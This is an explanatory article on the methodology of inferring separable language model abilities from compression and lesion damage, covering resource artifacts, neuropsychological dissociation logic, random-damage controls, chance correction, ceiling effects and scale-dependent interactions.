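# Task difficulty, ceiling effects and resource artifacts in claims that language model abilities are separable

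## What a dissociation is, and how one shared resource can imitate it

A dissociation occurs when damage to a system impairs one ability but leaves another more or less intact. Physicians and psychologists have used dissociations since the early nineteenth century to work out which parts of the mind can operate without which others. Researchers now draw the same kind of conclusion about language models.

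A typical claim starts when an engineer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. The compressed model fails closed-book questions, which it must answer from what it learned in training ("Who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*?"), but it still picks up a pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt. The engineer concludes that recalling facts and learning from the prompt are separate abilities with separate machinery. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) reported that removing more than 30% of a model's weights harmed fact recall, while learning from the prompt survived the removal of 60 to 70%. The paper suggested that a fairly small fraction of the weights is responsible for learning from the prompt.

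They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if both abilities used the same machinery and recall needed more of it. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injury affects the mind, met this problem decades earlier and worked out much of how to deal with it.

### What the damage does, and what the score records

A trained language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. Pruning sets a share of these weights to zero. One of the better methods, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of the signal that reaches it and removes the weights with the smallest products. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, which rounds each number to the nearest value on a coarser grid. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable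 order under compression*, quantized models from 16 bits per weight to between four and two. Ablation switches off whole parts of a model, such as single units or entire layers, usually to learn what those parts do.

Damage is any change that removes or corrupts part of a trained model. A lesion is damage aimed at chosen components rather than spread at random. The dose is the amount of damage, for example the share of weights set to zero. The intact model is the model before the damage, and its score on a task is the baseline for that task.

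The score is usually the share of questions a model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. What counts as right varies; Jin and colleagues accepted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly. On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model that has lost all the ability being tested still gets a quarter or a half of the questions right by guessing. A ten-point drop on one benchmark therefore need not mean the same loss as a ten-point drop on another.

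### Rats, monkeys and two memory patients

Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the logic of dissociation to the French physician Bouillaud, who held in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if injury can disrupt each without the other. Experiments on rats complicate this principle. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that rats' memory of a complex maze was seriously impaired when more than 15% of the cortex was destroyed, wherever the damage fell. Their memory of a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. An experimenter who tested only rats missing 30% of the cortex would have found one habit badly damaged and the other intact, and might well have assigned the two habits to different parts of the brain.

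Lashley's other results are evidence against that reading. Destroying equal amounts of cortex impaired the maze habit equally, wherever the damage was. He concluded that one area can work at different levels of complexity, and that injury can limit the complex functions without disturbing the simple ones. The maze comparison is rough, because Lashley had no extensive series of tests with different mazes and compared his own cases with those of another investigator, Cameron. But he had a similar result from monkeys that his colleague Jacobsen had trained to open several simple puzzle boxes and one box that combined all their latches. After their frontal or parietal lobes were destroyed, the monkeys still opened the simple boxes but failed the combined one. Since they could work each latch alone, it is hard to say that the operation removed a particular skill, unless putting latches in sequence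 is itself a skill.

Lashley accepted that some functions are localized. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after injury to the area striata, a part of the visual cortex. Destroying that area also abolished the maze habit, even in rats that had been blind when they learned it. The same lesion could thus have a specific effect on one task and a general effect, due to its size, on another.

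*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts an argument that the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber made in 1955. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if it spares the ability to tell them apart by touch, Teuber argued, the temporal lobes may not specialize in vision. Both abilities could depend on the same region, with visual discrimination more vulnerable to damage there. He proposed that better evidence of specialization would be a lesion elsewhere that impaired discrimination by touch and spared discrimination by sight.

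Later usage follows this proposal. In a single dissociation, one kind of damage impairs task I and spares task II, or impairs it much less. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task I more than task II, and another lesion does the reverse. (A stricter version, the crossover, also requires that the two lesions change places when compared on each task.)

The standard example is the patient known as HM, who had parts of the medial temporal lobe surgically removed on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. His case alone did not require two independent systems, because the dominant model of the 1960s could explain it. In that model, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything that short-term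 memory needed plus something more, which HM had lost.

That model rules out a patient with the opposite problem, but Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then described one, KF. A severe head injury had damaged his left parietal lobe. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material at a normal level on a standard test of long-term memory. The case moved psychologists towards models in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store used to repeat digits.

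### When one resource is enough

In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice called the weakness of the single dissociation a resource artifact. Such a dissociation appears because two tasks respond differently to the loss of something they both use. His example is a patient who can read frequent words but not infrequent ones. Rare words demand more of the same reading system, so there is no need to propose a separate system for them. Shallice's later summary, *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (2011), gives resource differences as an example of the artifacts that can arise when researchers infer the organisation of the normal mind from single patients.

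An example from Chater and Ganis (1991), *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, shows how one shared resource can imitate a dissociation. Many people who walk normally can hardly run. Running uses the same legs and lungs as walking but needs more from them, so a body at half capacity may manage walking but not running. Presumably no one can run but not walk, because any loss of the shared resource that spoils walking has already spoiled running. This is why Teuber's demand for the reverse case has force. Running and throwing, however, dissociate in both directions, as people with broken legs and people with broken arms show.

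Some language models show a pattern similar to that of Shallice's reader of common words. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) finds that small, heavily quantized models still used rare words in their text that they could no longer define. The paper concludes that the damage affects the construction of meaning, not the inclusion of the word. That may be right, but definitions may also be harder to produce than words, and the lost definitions may be the ones the intact model only just got right. As future work, the paper proposes testing whether the lost definitions were disproportionately such close decisions, which requires output probabilities that the original runs did not record.

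Davies places two conditions on a resource. Damage to a component reduces the amount of resource available, and as the resource shrinks, performance on a task that uses it gets worse or at least does not improve. A task's performance/resource curve plots the score on the task against the remaining resource. The argument assumes nothing about the curve's shape beyond the second condition, and tasks that use the same machinery can have differently shaped curves.

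Bates and colleagues sketch three curves relating capacity to performance. On a straight line, performance falls in proportion to capacity. Researchers often assume this shape, though it is fairly rare in studies of attention. Performance on well-practised tasks tends to stay near its maximum until a good deal of capacity is lost, then drops sharply. Other tasks follow an S-shaped curve, where losing up to 30% of capacity has almost no measurable effect. The intact score does not show which curve a task follows. Bates and colleagues point out that when healthy people rarely make an error on either of two tests, their scores reveal almost nothing about how performance on each would fall if capacity declined. The same is true of an intact model with two high baselines.

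Some pruning results appear to contradict the assumption that performance never improves as a resource shrinks. Jin and colleagues found that a pruned OPT-30B scored 9.7% higher than the intact model on questions whose prompt contained an invented answer that contradicted the real one. A pruned LLaMA-13B gained 3.5% on questions that came with supporting evidence. Some of this may be noise. The fact stored in the weights may also interfere with the invented answer in the prompt, so that weakening the stored fact helps. If so, the task depends on two things that work against each other, and a single shrinking resource can't describe it. Researchers who suspect that a dissociation is a resource artifact should therefore first check whether either score rises as more of the model is pruned.

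### A worked example

Suppose two tasks depend on exactly the same mechanisms in a model, and each score is rescaled so that 0 is chance performance and 1 is the intact model's score. Let *h* be the amount of damage, and suppose the robust task scores exp(−*h*) and the fragile task scores exp(−4*h*). Both scores fall smoothly as damage increases, and a given amount of damage lowers the fragile task's score as much as four times that amount would lower the robust task's.

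| Dose *h* | Robust task, exp(−*h*) | Fragile task, exp(−4*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 37% |
| 0.46 | 63% | 16% |
| 1 | 37% | 2% |

At *h* = 0.25 the model keeps 78% of one ability and 37% of the other. The damage was untargeted. It lowered a single quantity that both tasks depend on, and this loss reduced their scores by different amounts. Most readers would call those scores a clear dissociation, and a paper could present them as one.

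The size of the gap between the two scores depends on how much damage the experimenter does. It is largest at a dose of about 0.46. With much less damage both abilities look spared, and with much more both look lost, so three laboratories using different doses could report an association, a dissociation and a general collapse from the same two tasks. Measuring how much damage each task tolerates has the same problem. Jin and colleagues compared tasks by the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its baseline. Under a 5% rule, the robust task in the table tolerates a dose of 0.051 and the fragile task a dose of 0.013. This fourfold difference, which looks like a difference in resilience, comes entirely from the 4 in the exponent.

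These curves have an empirical basis. Wang and Bagci damaged eight models in seven ways and fitted every task with an expression of this form, in which each dose has one strength shared by all tasks and each task has its own exponent. Within a single model and type of damage, the expression accounted for 87 to 95% of the variance for added noise, random zeroing of weights and random ablation of units, and 70 to 93% for the pruning and quantization methods. A fourfold difference between exponents is also plausible. When Wang and Bagci asked models to write each answer twice in a fixed template, instead of choosing it from a few candidates, the typical exponent on the same 16 tasks rose eightfold under random damage.

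A good fit of this kind does not prove that all the tasks share their machinery. Even if two tasks used entirely separate circuits, damage spread evenly over the whole model would weaken both together, and one strength per dose would still describe the result. So the single dissociation under unselective damage is no better evidence for one system than for two.

The results that the single-resource account rules out are more useful. In the worked example, the fragile score equals the robust score raised to the fourth power at every dose. No dose of the original damage could therefore leave the fragile task at 70% and the robust task at 50%, so a lesion that did would break the relation. In practice, the experimenter doesn't know the two curves. Jin and colleagues did consider the simplest form of the objection, that their prompt-based tasks were merely easy. They made one of the tasks harder,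 and the pruned models still performed well. But tasks can differ in their curves for reasons other than difficulty, including how they are scored.

A claim that two abilities are separate needs several checks, and their order matters. The first is to measure how much performance on both tasks falls under untargeted damage. The second is to put the scores on a common scale and correct them for chance, answer format, and ceiling and floor effects. The third is to match the tasks on difficulty, reliability and discriminating power (how well a test separates stronger performers from weaker ones). The last is to look for a crossover between two lesions and ask which other explanations it would still allow.

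## Measuring what unselective damage does first

Researchers usually compare a damaged model with the intact one. This shows which scores fell furthest, but some scores fall further than others under any damage. To claim that a lesion or compression method singled out one ability, researchers need to know how far each score would have fallen under unselective damage. The right comparison is therefore the same model under random damage, at several doses, with the same overall loss.

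### Why the intact model is not enough

Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, divided the scores of more than 35 compressed models by those of their uncompressed originals. Broad academic knowledge usually held up better than rarer knowledge about particular roles, and the gap was wider after pruning than after quantization. They concluded that compression redistributes a model's abilities instead of lowering them all equally. But untargeted damage also lowers abilities unequally. In the worked example above, it opened a gap between two abilities, and a larger dose widened the gap up to a point. Pruning did more harm overall than quantization in this study, so a larger dose of untargeted damage could explain the wider gap after pruning.

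The same doubt applies to the largest published gaps between abilities. *UniComp* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3.1-8B, pruned with Wanda, kept about 84% of its score on knowledge benchmarks and 40% on reasoning benchmarks. Whether Wanda selectively harmed reasoning depends on how equally severe random damage affects scores on the same two groups of benchmarks.

Comparing a damaged network only with the undamaged one is a practice older than work on language models. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) switched off single units in a small network that recognized handwritten digits, and compared each result with the undamaged network. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 and by less than 10 points on 0, 2, 3 and 5. Overall accuracy fell by 44.5 points, and without a comparison to other damage that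 lowers it by the same amount, it is hard to know whether those four digits would have been affected first anyway. Removing a different unit mainly lowered accuracy on the digit 1, which is better evidence that the choice of unit mattered.

Some lesion studies include a random control, usually one that removes the same number of weights or units. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses one to separate the effect of a structured lesion from that of removing parameters at all. This is an improvement, but lesions of equal size don't necessarily do equal harm. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), random lesions to 2% of the model left its replies largely coherent, while lesions of the same size aimed at selected units reduced them to fragments and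 repetition. The aimed lesions clearly did more damage, but this comparison can't show whether they did a different kind of damage, because the randomly lesioned model was nearly intact and had no pattern of losses to compare.

Matching on overall loss removes this problem. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* when they compared lesions in two parts of a model that had produced similar numbers of language symptoms.

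### Building the random control

Wang and Bagci built random controls for eight instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, which is a good one to copy, uses four kinds of random damage.

| Random damage | What the experimenter does | Range of doses over the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds a random number to every weight, with a spread set as a fraction of the spread of weights in the same matrix | 0.018 to 0.46 |
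| Zeroing | Sets a random share of the weights in every matrix to zero | 0.5% to 24% |
| Neuron ablation | Silences a random share of the hidden units in the feed-forward parts of the model | 0.8% to 53% |
| Layer removal | Deletes whole layers at random, sparing the first and the last | 1 to 16 layers |

Testing four kinds of random damage is better than testing one because each kind affects the model differently. Noise changes every weight slightly, whereas layer removal takes out a few large blocks and leaves the rest untouched. A pattern of losses that appears under all four depends little on the kind of damage. The damage also has to be truly random. Wang and Bagci reviewed 20 earlier studies and found that a recurring fault was "random" damage that the experimenters had in fact ordered by importance.

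To set the doses of damage, they used a small set of calibration questions to find the amount at which a model kept 95% of its ability, then 85%, and so on through eight steps down to 8%. Ability here is the average score over the tasks that the intact model does well, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Layers come in whole numbers, so they tried every possible count of layers until the score fell below 8%. Some of the calibration questions, including all 33 on capital cities, also appeared in the main test, but this probably did little harm because those questions only set the scale of the doses.

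Different methods had to remove very different shares of the weights to cause the same loss. Random zeroing had to remove at most 24% of the weights to reach the bottom of the scale, while Wanda, which removes the weights that matter least, had to remove up to 75%. Even two sensible-looking pruning rules can have very different effects when they remove the same share of weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing half the weights with Wanda raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 30%, while removing the half with the smallest magnitudes raised it more than a hundredfold.

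Matching on overall loss also requires deciding which tasks to include in the average. If they include the ability that the lesion supposedly impairs, a truly selective lesion shifts the average and makes the match invalid. It is safer to fix a few reference tasks in advance, and some of them need to be fragile. For one analysis, Wang and Bagci first planned to use the four tasks with the most usable data, but realized that these were all robust and would hardly change under compression. Before making any predictions, they switched to four tasks that ranged from fragile to robust.

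Finally, each random damage needs several seeds, meaning several independent draws of which weights, units or layers to hit. Wang and Bagci used three.

### One dial and many rates

With the controls in place, Wang and Bagci added three compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT remove weights, while GPTQ rounds them to lower precision. SparseGPT and GPTQ also adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the errors this introduces. All three use sample text to decide what to remove or how to round. Wang and Bagci tested 16 tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and answering science questions. They posed each task in four answer formats, ranging from choosing among candidates to writing the answer twice. They evaluated more than 1,100 damaged conditions, and recorded their main predictions and the pass marks for them before collecting the data.

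The formula they fitted to every task and format has the same form as the curves in the worked example:

*c* = exp(−*n* · *h*)

where *c* is the chance-corrected score, *h* the strength of the dose and *n* the rate for one task in one format. In Wang and Bagci's image, the damage turns a single dial and each task fails at its own rate as the dial turns. Taking logarithms gives −log *c* = *n* · *h*, so a whole table of tasks against doses reduces to one number per row and one per column, which is why they call the model rank-one. For Qwen2.5-7B under noise, 54 measures at eight doses make up to 432 scores. Sixty-two numbers account for 94% of the variance in their logarithms.

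A resource artifact would produce exactly this fit, but so would two tasks with separate machinery, and the two cases can give identical scores. Suppose each answer on task I depends on 100 particular weights, each answer on task II depends on 400 others, and an answer fails if any of its weights becomes zero. If an experimenter zeroes a random share *p* of all weights, an answer on task I succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^100 and an answer on task II with probability (1 − *p*)^400. With *h* = −log(1 − *p*), these probabilities are exp(−100*h*) and exp(−400*h*), which is the rank-one model with rates of 100 and 400. At *p* = 0.25% the scores are 78% and 37%, the same as in the earlier example, where the two tasks shared all their machinery.

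Wang and Bagci's explanation of the formula does not need shared machinery either. It treats damage as a disturbance that changes an answer once it exceeds the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, and each answer has its own gap. A good fit therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that random damage alone produces dissociations of a certain size in this model.

*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly the same expression from different data. In its formula, the score after pruning a share *r* of the model is the intact score times a constant times (1 − *r*)^α, with a separate α for each task. The last factor is again exp(−α*h*), but the constant is new. It allows an initial drop that the exponent does not capture, and leaving it out doubled the prediction error from 0.05 to 0.10. A strict single dial does not allow such a drop, so the two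 results agree on the general shape but not on this detail.

### How far the order of failure is shared

Fitting each kind of damage separately does not show whether the rates agree across kinds. Wang and Bagci split each rate into a part due to the task and a part due to the answer format, then correlated the task parts between conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tasks fail in the same order, with the same relative spacing, in both conditions.

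| Comparison of task rates | Correlation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two random damages, same model | 0.904 (median) | 35 pairs in 7 models |
| Same random damage, different models | 0.832 to 0.913 (medians) | 69 pairs |
| Compression against random damage, same model | 0.875 (median) | 18 pairs |
| Wanda, different models | 0.924 (median) | |
| SparseGPT, different models | 0.927 (median) | |
| GPTQ, different models | 0.095 (median) | 6 pairs |
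| Removal of late layers against noise, same model | −0.04, 0.53, 0.54 | 3 models |

Different random damages agree about as closely as the measurements allow. Two seeds of the same damage agreed at 0.883, and single seeds of two different damages agreed at 0.779. Averaging over seeds raised the agreement between different damages to 0.904, and correcting for the remaining seed noise raised it to between 0.92 and 0.94.

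Within a model, compression with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ mostly harmed tasks in the same order as random damage. This is surprising because all three methods choose what to change by its effect on real text, so one might expect each to protect some abilities and sacrifice others. The correlation was still 0.727 after Wang and Bagci dropped the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, so the agreement did not come only from a few very easy and very hard tasks. Shuffling the task labels produced a correlation above 0.184 only 5% of the time.

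Some effects may still be specific to one kind of damage. A single set of rates for all seven kinds explained 72 to 82% of the variance in each model, while separate rates for each kind explained 84 to 91%. Some of that difference must come from the extra flexibility of separate rates, but some may reflect real differences between kinds of damage. The shared order is also much weaker for individual questions than for tasks. The correlation between whether a question survived one kind of damage and whether it survived another was only 0.17 to 0.33, and it was no higher between two seeds of the same kind.

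Predicting how much accuracy remains is a harder test. Wang and Bagci estimated the strength of each compressed condition from their four reference tasks, then used the rates from random damage to predict accuracy on the other twelve. The typical error was 0.110 to 0.118, compared with 0.200 to 0.213 when assuming that every ability declines equally. Rates from other model families gave errors of 0.117 to 0.125, almost as low as those from the model's own rates, so most of the pattern comes from the task and its format. The prediction also does not depend on the formula, since reading each task's loss directly from other damaged models at the same overall loss gave errors of 0.115 to 0.125.

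These errors exceeded the limit of 0.10 that Wang and Bagci had set in advance. In a later, exploratory check, they found a likely reason. Two runs of the same kind of random damage, at the same dose and on the same model, differed in accuracy on a single task by a median of 0.117, or almost 12 percentage points. The runs differed only in which weights, units or layers the damage hit. Too few test questions can't explain a gap this large, because each task had 300, and two fresh samples of that size would typically differ by only about 3 points if the model's true accuracy were the same. A ten-point gap between a lesion and one random control is therefore not unusual.

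### Where the shared order breaks

Selective effects are most likely to turn up where the predictions failed.

GPTQ is the clearest case. Its order of failure agreed with random damage at 0.53 to 0.90 within a model, but at only 0.095 between models. Rounding weights in this way may harm different abilities in different models. The measurement may also be weak, since Wang and Bagci had only three or four usable GPTQ settings per model, each run once, compared with 24 noise runs per model. An extra test with crude two-bit quantization adds to the suspicion that the difference is real in at least one model. The two-bit results agreed well with random damage in most of the models they could measure, but in Qwen2.5-7B the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.42.

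Late-layer removal produces the order that differs most from the shared one. Wang and Bagci deleted a run of consecutive layers just before the last one, which is a lesion rather than random damage. They predicted that it would agree less with noise than the random damages agree with each other. This held in all three models they could measure, and in Qwen2.5-7B there was no agreement (−0.04, against 0.90 among the random damages). They had required five models, so they count the test as not met, but the consistent result in three is still a reason to think that the location of the damage matters.

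The order also did not hold reliably for long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling (producing a correctly formed request to a piece of software). They ranked each task among all the measures for its model, under noise and under Wanda. The two ranks were within 25 percentile points of each other in only 10 of the 16 task-model pairs, short of the 12 they required. Mathematics became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. Wanda may hurt long outputs in a way that noise doesn't, because a reasoning chain gives damage many chances to do harm, or it may hurt reasoning itself. The result does not distinguish these explanations, but it does mean that the short-answer profile is a poor control for claims about reasoning or code.

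Scale is a smaller worry. Within the Qwen family, the agreement between random damages fell from 0.96 to 0.91 to 0.76 as the models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, then rose to 0.84 at 32 billion. These results don't show what happens in much larger models.

### Independent evidence

All of this comes from one recent preprint. Preregistration makes its results more credible, but several of the later tests, including the accuracy predictions, used model outputs that already existed. The other relevant studies partly agree with it.

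Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, report that compression harms abilities "in no fixed order". They measured mathematics, code and question answering in twelve public models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, after pruning 30% of the weights or rounding them to four bits. The ability that suffered most differed from model to model. These results do not clearly contradict Wang and Bagci's order, because two of the three abilities involve long answers, where that order also failed. Cheng and colleagues also compared models at the same compression setting rather than at the same overall loss, and the damage at one setting varied a hundredfold. Their score was the probability the model gave to a reference answer, which can change differently from accuracy, and did in some of their own tests on the Pythia models.

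As Cheng and colleagues pruned more weights from Pythia, its losses on mathematics and code rose along a common curve, scaled differently for each, much as they would if both depended on a single resource. Question-answering loss, however, improved at some levels of pruning and worsened at others in every version of the model they tested. The decline of a single resource would not produce that pattern. If accuracy shows the same reversal, question answering would need a separate explanation.

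Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, did find a consistent order in which abilities declined, though in one model. They pruned whole attention heads and feed-forward channels from Llama 3.1 8B. With 30% removed, its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41. Knowledge and reasoning kept more than half their accuracy at 50%, and basic language modelling declined last. The regular order fits Wang and Bagci's account, but the early decline in instruction following does not, because IFEval was always among the most robust quarter of measures in Wang and Bagci's four models. Perhaps removing whole heads particularly harms instruction following, or perhaps the knowledge scores appear robust because most of those tests are multiple choice. Salim and colleagues have no random control, and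 running one on the same Llama would help a lot in deciding between these explanations.

*Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate curves for how quantization affects memorizing, applying and reasoning with knowledge. Reasoning was nearly 40% more sensitive to the number of bits than the other two. This is consistent with each task having its own rate of decline, but it does not show whether those rates stay the same when the kind of damage changes.

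### When a lesion becomes a candidate

The evidence supports treating a lesion as a candidate for selectivity only when its pattern of scores across tasks differs from the pattern under random damage, at the same overall loss, by more than random-damage runs differ from each other.

Three seeds are too few to apply this rule to a single lesion. If the lesion is no different in kind from the random runs, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with them, so with three random runs it will score lowest on a given task one time in four by chance. With nineteen, that falls to one time in twenty. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) draws its random comparisons from 4,000 lesioned conditions for each of 50 seeds, so much larger controls are feasible.

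Testing each task separately makes chance findings likely again. With 16 independent tasks and a one-in-twenty chance on each, a random lesion would come out lowest on at least one task more than half the time. It is better to give each run a single score. A random run's score is the sum, across tasks, of its squared differences from the average of the other random runs. The lesion's score is calculated the same way, using the average of all the random runs. The lesion is worth pursuing if its score exceeds all nineteen others.

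## Putting the scores on a common scale: chance, answer format, ceiling and floor

Adding up a lesion's score differences across tasks makes sense only if a given difference means about the same on every task. Raw accuracy doesn't meet that condition, because the same loss of ability can lower accuracy by different amounts on a test where the model can guess, a test it almost always passes and a test that requires a particular answer format.

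### Subtracting chance

Because guessing alone earns about 25% on a four-option test, the most a model can lose there is the distance from its baseline down to chance. The chance-corrected score expresses what remains as a share of that distance:

*c* = (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

Suppose that damaging a model lowers its score on a four-option test from 70% to 55%, and on a free-answer test, where guessing almost never works, from 70% to 50%. The score falls further on the free-answer test, by 20 points against 15. But guessing alone would give 25% on the four-option test, so the model started only 45 points above chance there and lost a third of that margin. On the free-answer test it started about 70 points above chance and lost 29% of that margin. After correcting for chance, the loss is larger on the four-option test.

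Public leaderboards use a similar method. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how the Open LLM Leaderboard rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. The main difference is that damage studies put the intact model's score, rather than a perfect score, at the top of the scale.

The correction depends on an accurate chance level. The leaderboard assumed ten options per question on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. A forum user, ekurtic, pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that only 83% of the questions have ten options and the others have between three and nine, so true chance lies between 10.2% and 14%. This difference hardly matters for a model that scores 70%. But for a model that falls from 30% to 20%, the corrected loss is 50% if chance is 10% and 62.5% if chance is 14%.

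Chance is harder to define when the model writes its answer. A model that picks a letter at random gets 25% on a four-option test, but a badly damaged model may not write a letter at all. Wang and Bagci point to a quantization study by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which a model rounded to two bits scored 3.7% on the four-option benchmark MMLU, and 26.1% with five worked examples in the prompt. The gain only brings the model up to chance, so it may not reflect greater ability, as the examples may simply have got the model to write one of the four letters.

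Wang and Bagci set chance at one divided by the number of options whenever the prompt listed the options or asked for yes or no. They repeated their main analyses with chance set to zero for every written answer. Tasks still failed in much the same order under different kinds of damage (correlation 0.83), so that result depends little on how chance is set. But choosing among candidates was now more robust than writing the answer in only five of eight models, short of the seven they had required, so the comparison of formats does depend on the chance level used.

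### Ceilings and floors

Correcting for chance fixes the bottom of the scale, but it doesn't make equal losses of ability produce equal losses of accuracy. Many models of test performance use a logistic curve instead, in which

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

and *x* is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the task. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The table shows three free-answer tasks that each lose one unit of ability.

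| Task | *x* before and after | Score before and after | Points lost | Share of intact score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.9 to 2.9 | 98% to 95% | 3 | 97% |
| Middling | 0 to −1 | 50% to 27% | 23 | 54% |
| Hard | −3 to −4 | 4.7% to 1.8% | 3 | 38% |

The easy and middling tasks lost exactly the same amount, but most readers would say that the damage spared the easy one and badly impaired the middling one. The hard task's scores are even harder to interpret. On a test of 300 questions, they amount to about 14 and 5 correct answers, so a few lucky answers would change the result. If the task offered four options, its score would fall from 28.6% to 26.3%, a drop smaller than the standard error of either score.

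A score that stays high after damage is weak evidence that the damage spared the ability. Bates and colleagues describe two hypothetical patients who have lost 25% and 70% of their capacity but look equally unimpaired on a well-practised task.

Statistical tests don't solve this problem. In the simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, the measured difference between two groups that really differed shrank towards zero as the ceiling or floor effect grew, and the confidence interval around it narrowed. Equivalence tests, which researchers use to support a claim of no difference, then wrongly favoured equivalence. Such a test on two scores of 98% will give a narrow confidence interval, but its result may be wrong.

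*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of language models that handle customer requests by calling software tools. On telecom tasks, two of the models scored close to the ceiling in both versions. Qwen-3.6-27B went from 96.3% at 16 bits to 96.9% at 4 bits, and Qwen-3.5-27B went from 98.2% to 96.3%. Neither change was significant. The paper also reports how often each model tried to call a tool that wasn't on its list. This share of calls hardly changed for Qwen-3.6-27B (0.38% to 0.47%) but rose significantly for Qwen-3.5-27B (0.26% to 1.21%). Only Qwen-3.6-27B can reasonably be called unharmed, and the task scores could not have distinguished the two models.

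A score can also be insensitive to errors when it is far below 100%. Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7% of the telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, while the share of its calls that went to unlisted tools rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per attempt, so a model can make many more failed calls and still complete the task. When Jang and colleagues counted only the successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. For the other models and settings, it grew by at most 0.2 points.

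Researchers who want to claim that an ability was spared should therefore use items hard enough that the intact model misses some of them, or count a finer kind of error than failure on the whole task.

### Why "more impaired" depends on the scale

Suppose damage lowers scores on three free-answer tasks as follows. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which is the *x* of the logistic curve.

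| Task | Intact | Damaged | Points lost | Share of score lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% | 9 | 9% | 2.40 |
| B | 70% | 45% | 25 | 36% | 1.05 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10 | 50% | 0.81 |

B has lost the most percentage points, C the largest share of its score, and A the most in log-odds, because its errors have increased tenfold. The scores alone don't show which task the damage affected most. Each measure assumes a different relation between ability and accuracy, and the researcher usually doesn't know the true relation.

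An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor, such as damage, depends on another, such as the task. A single dissociation is a claim that such an interaction exists. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that the probability of a correct response is interesting only so far as it reflects some underlying component of the mind. An interaction in the probabilities is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher specifies how the component maps onto them. A figure in *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory. Two experimental conditions have purely additive effects on the strength of a memory, but an interaction appears in the recall rates because the curve relating strength to recall is not straight.

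The problem also arises outside psychology. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a lung cancer study by Gustavsson and colleagues. Compared with people who had neither risk factor, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and people with both 43.1 times. If the two risks multiplied, the last figure would be about 221, so on that scale smoking and asbestos interact strongly. If the extra risks added, it would be 30.9, and the data were consistent with that. Berrington de González and Cox say researchers rarely have biological information that favours one scale over the other.

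An interaction is called removable if some transformation of the scale makes it disappear. The worked example in the opening section, with scores of exp(−*h*) and exp(−4*h*), contains one. Taking the logarithm of −log *c* gives log *h* for the robust task and log *h* + 1.39 for the fragile one. On this scale the gap is 1.39 at every dose, so the dissociation seen in the percentages disappears.

Rescaling can't remove a reversal, because it can't turn an increase and a decrease into the same effect. Berrington de González and Cox describe a hormone-replacement therapy associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (1.54 times that of women who never used it) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67 times). Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) conclude in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that, in psychology, interactions without a crossover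 depend on the measurement scale and don't allow unambiguous conclusions about hidden processes. This is one reason to prefer a crossover between two lesions.

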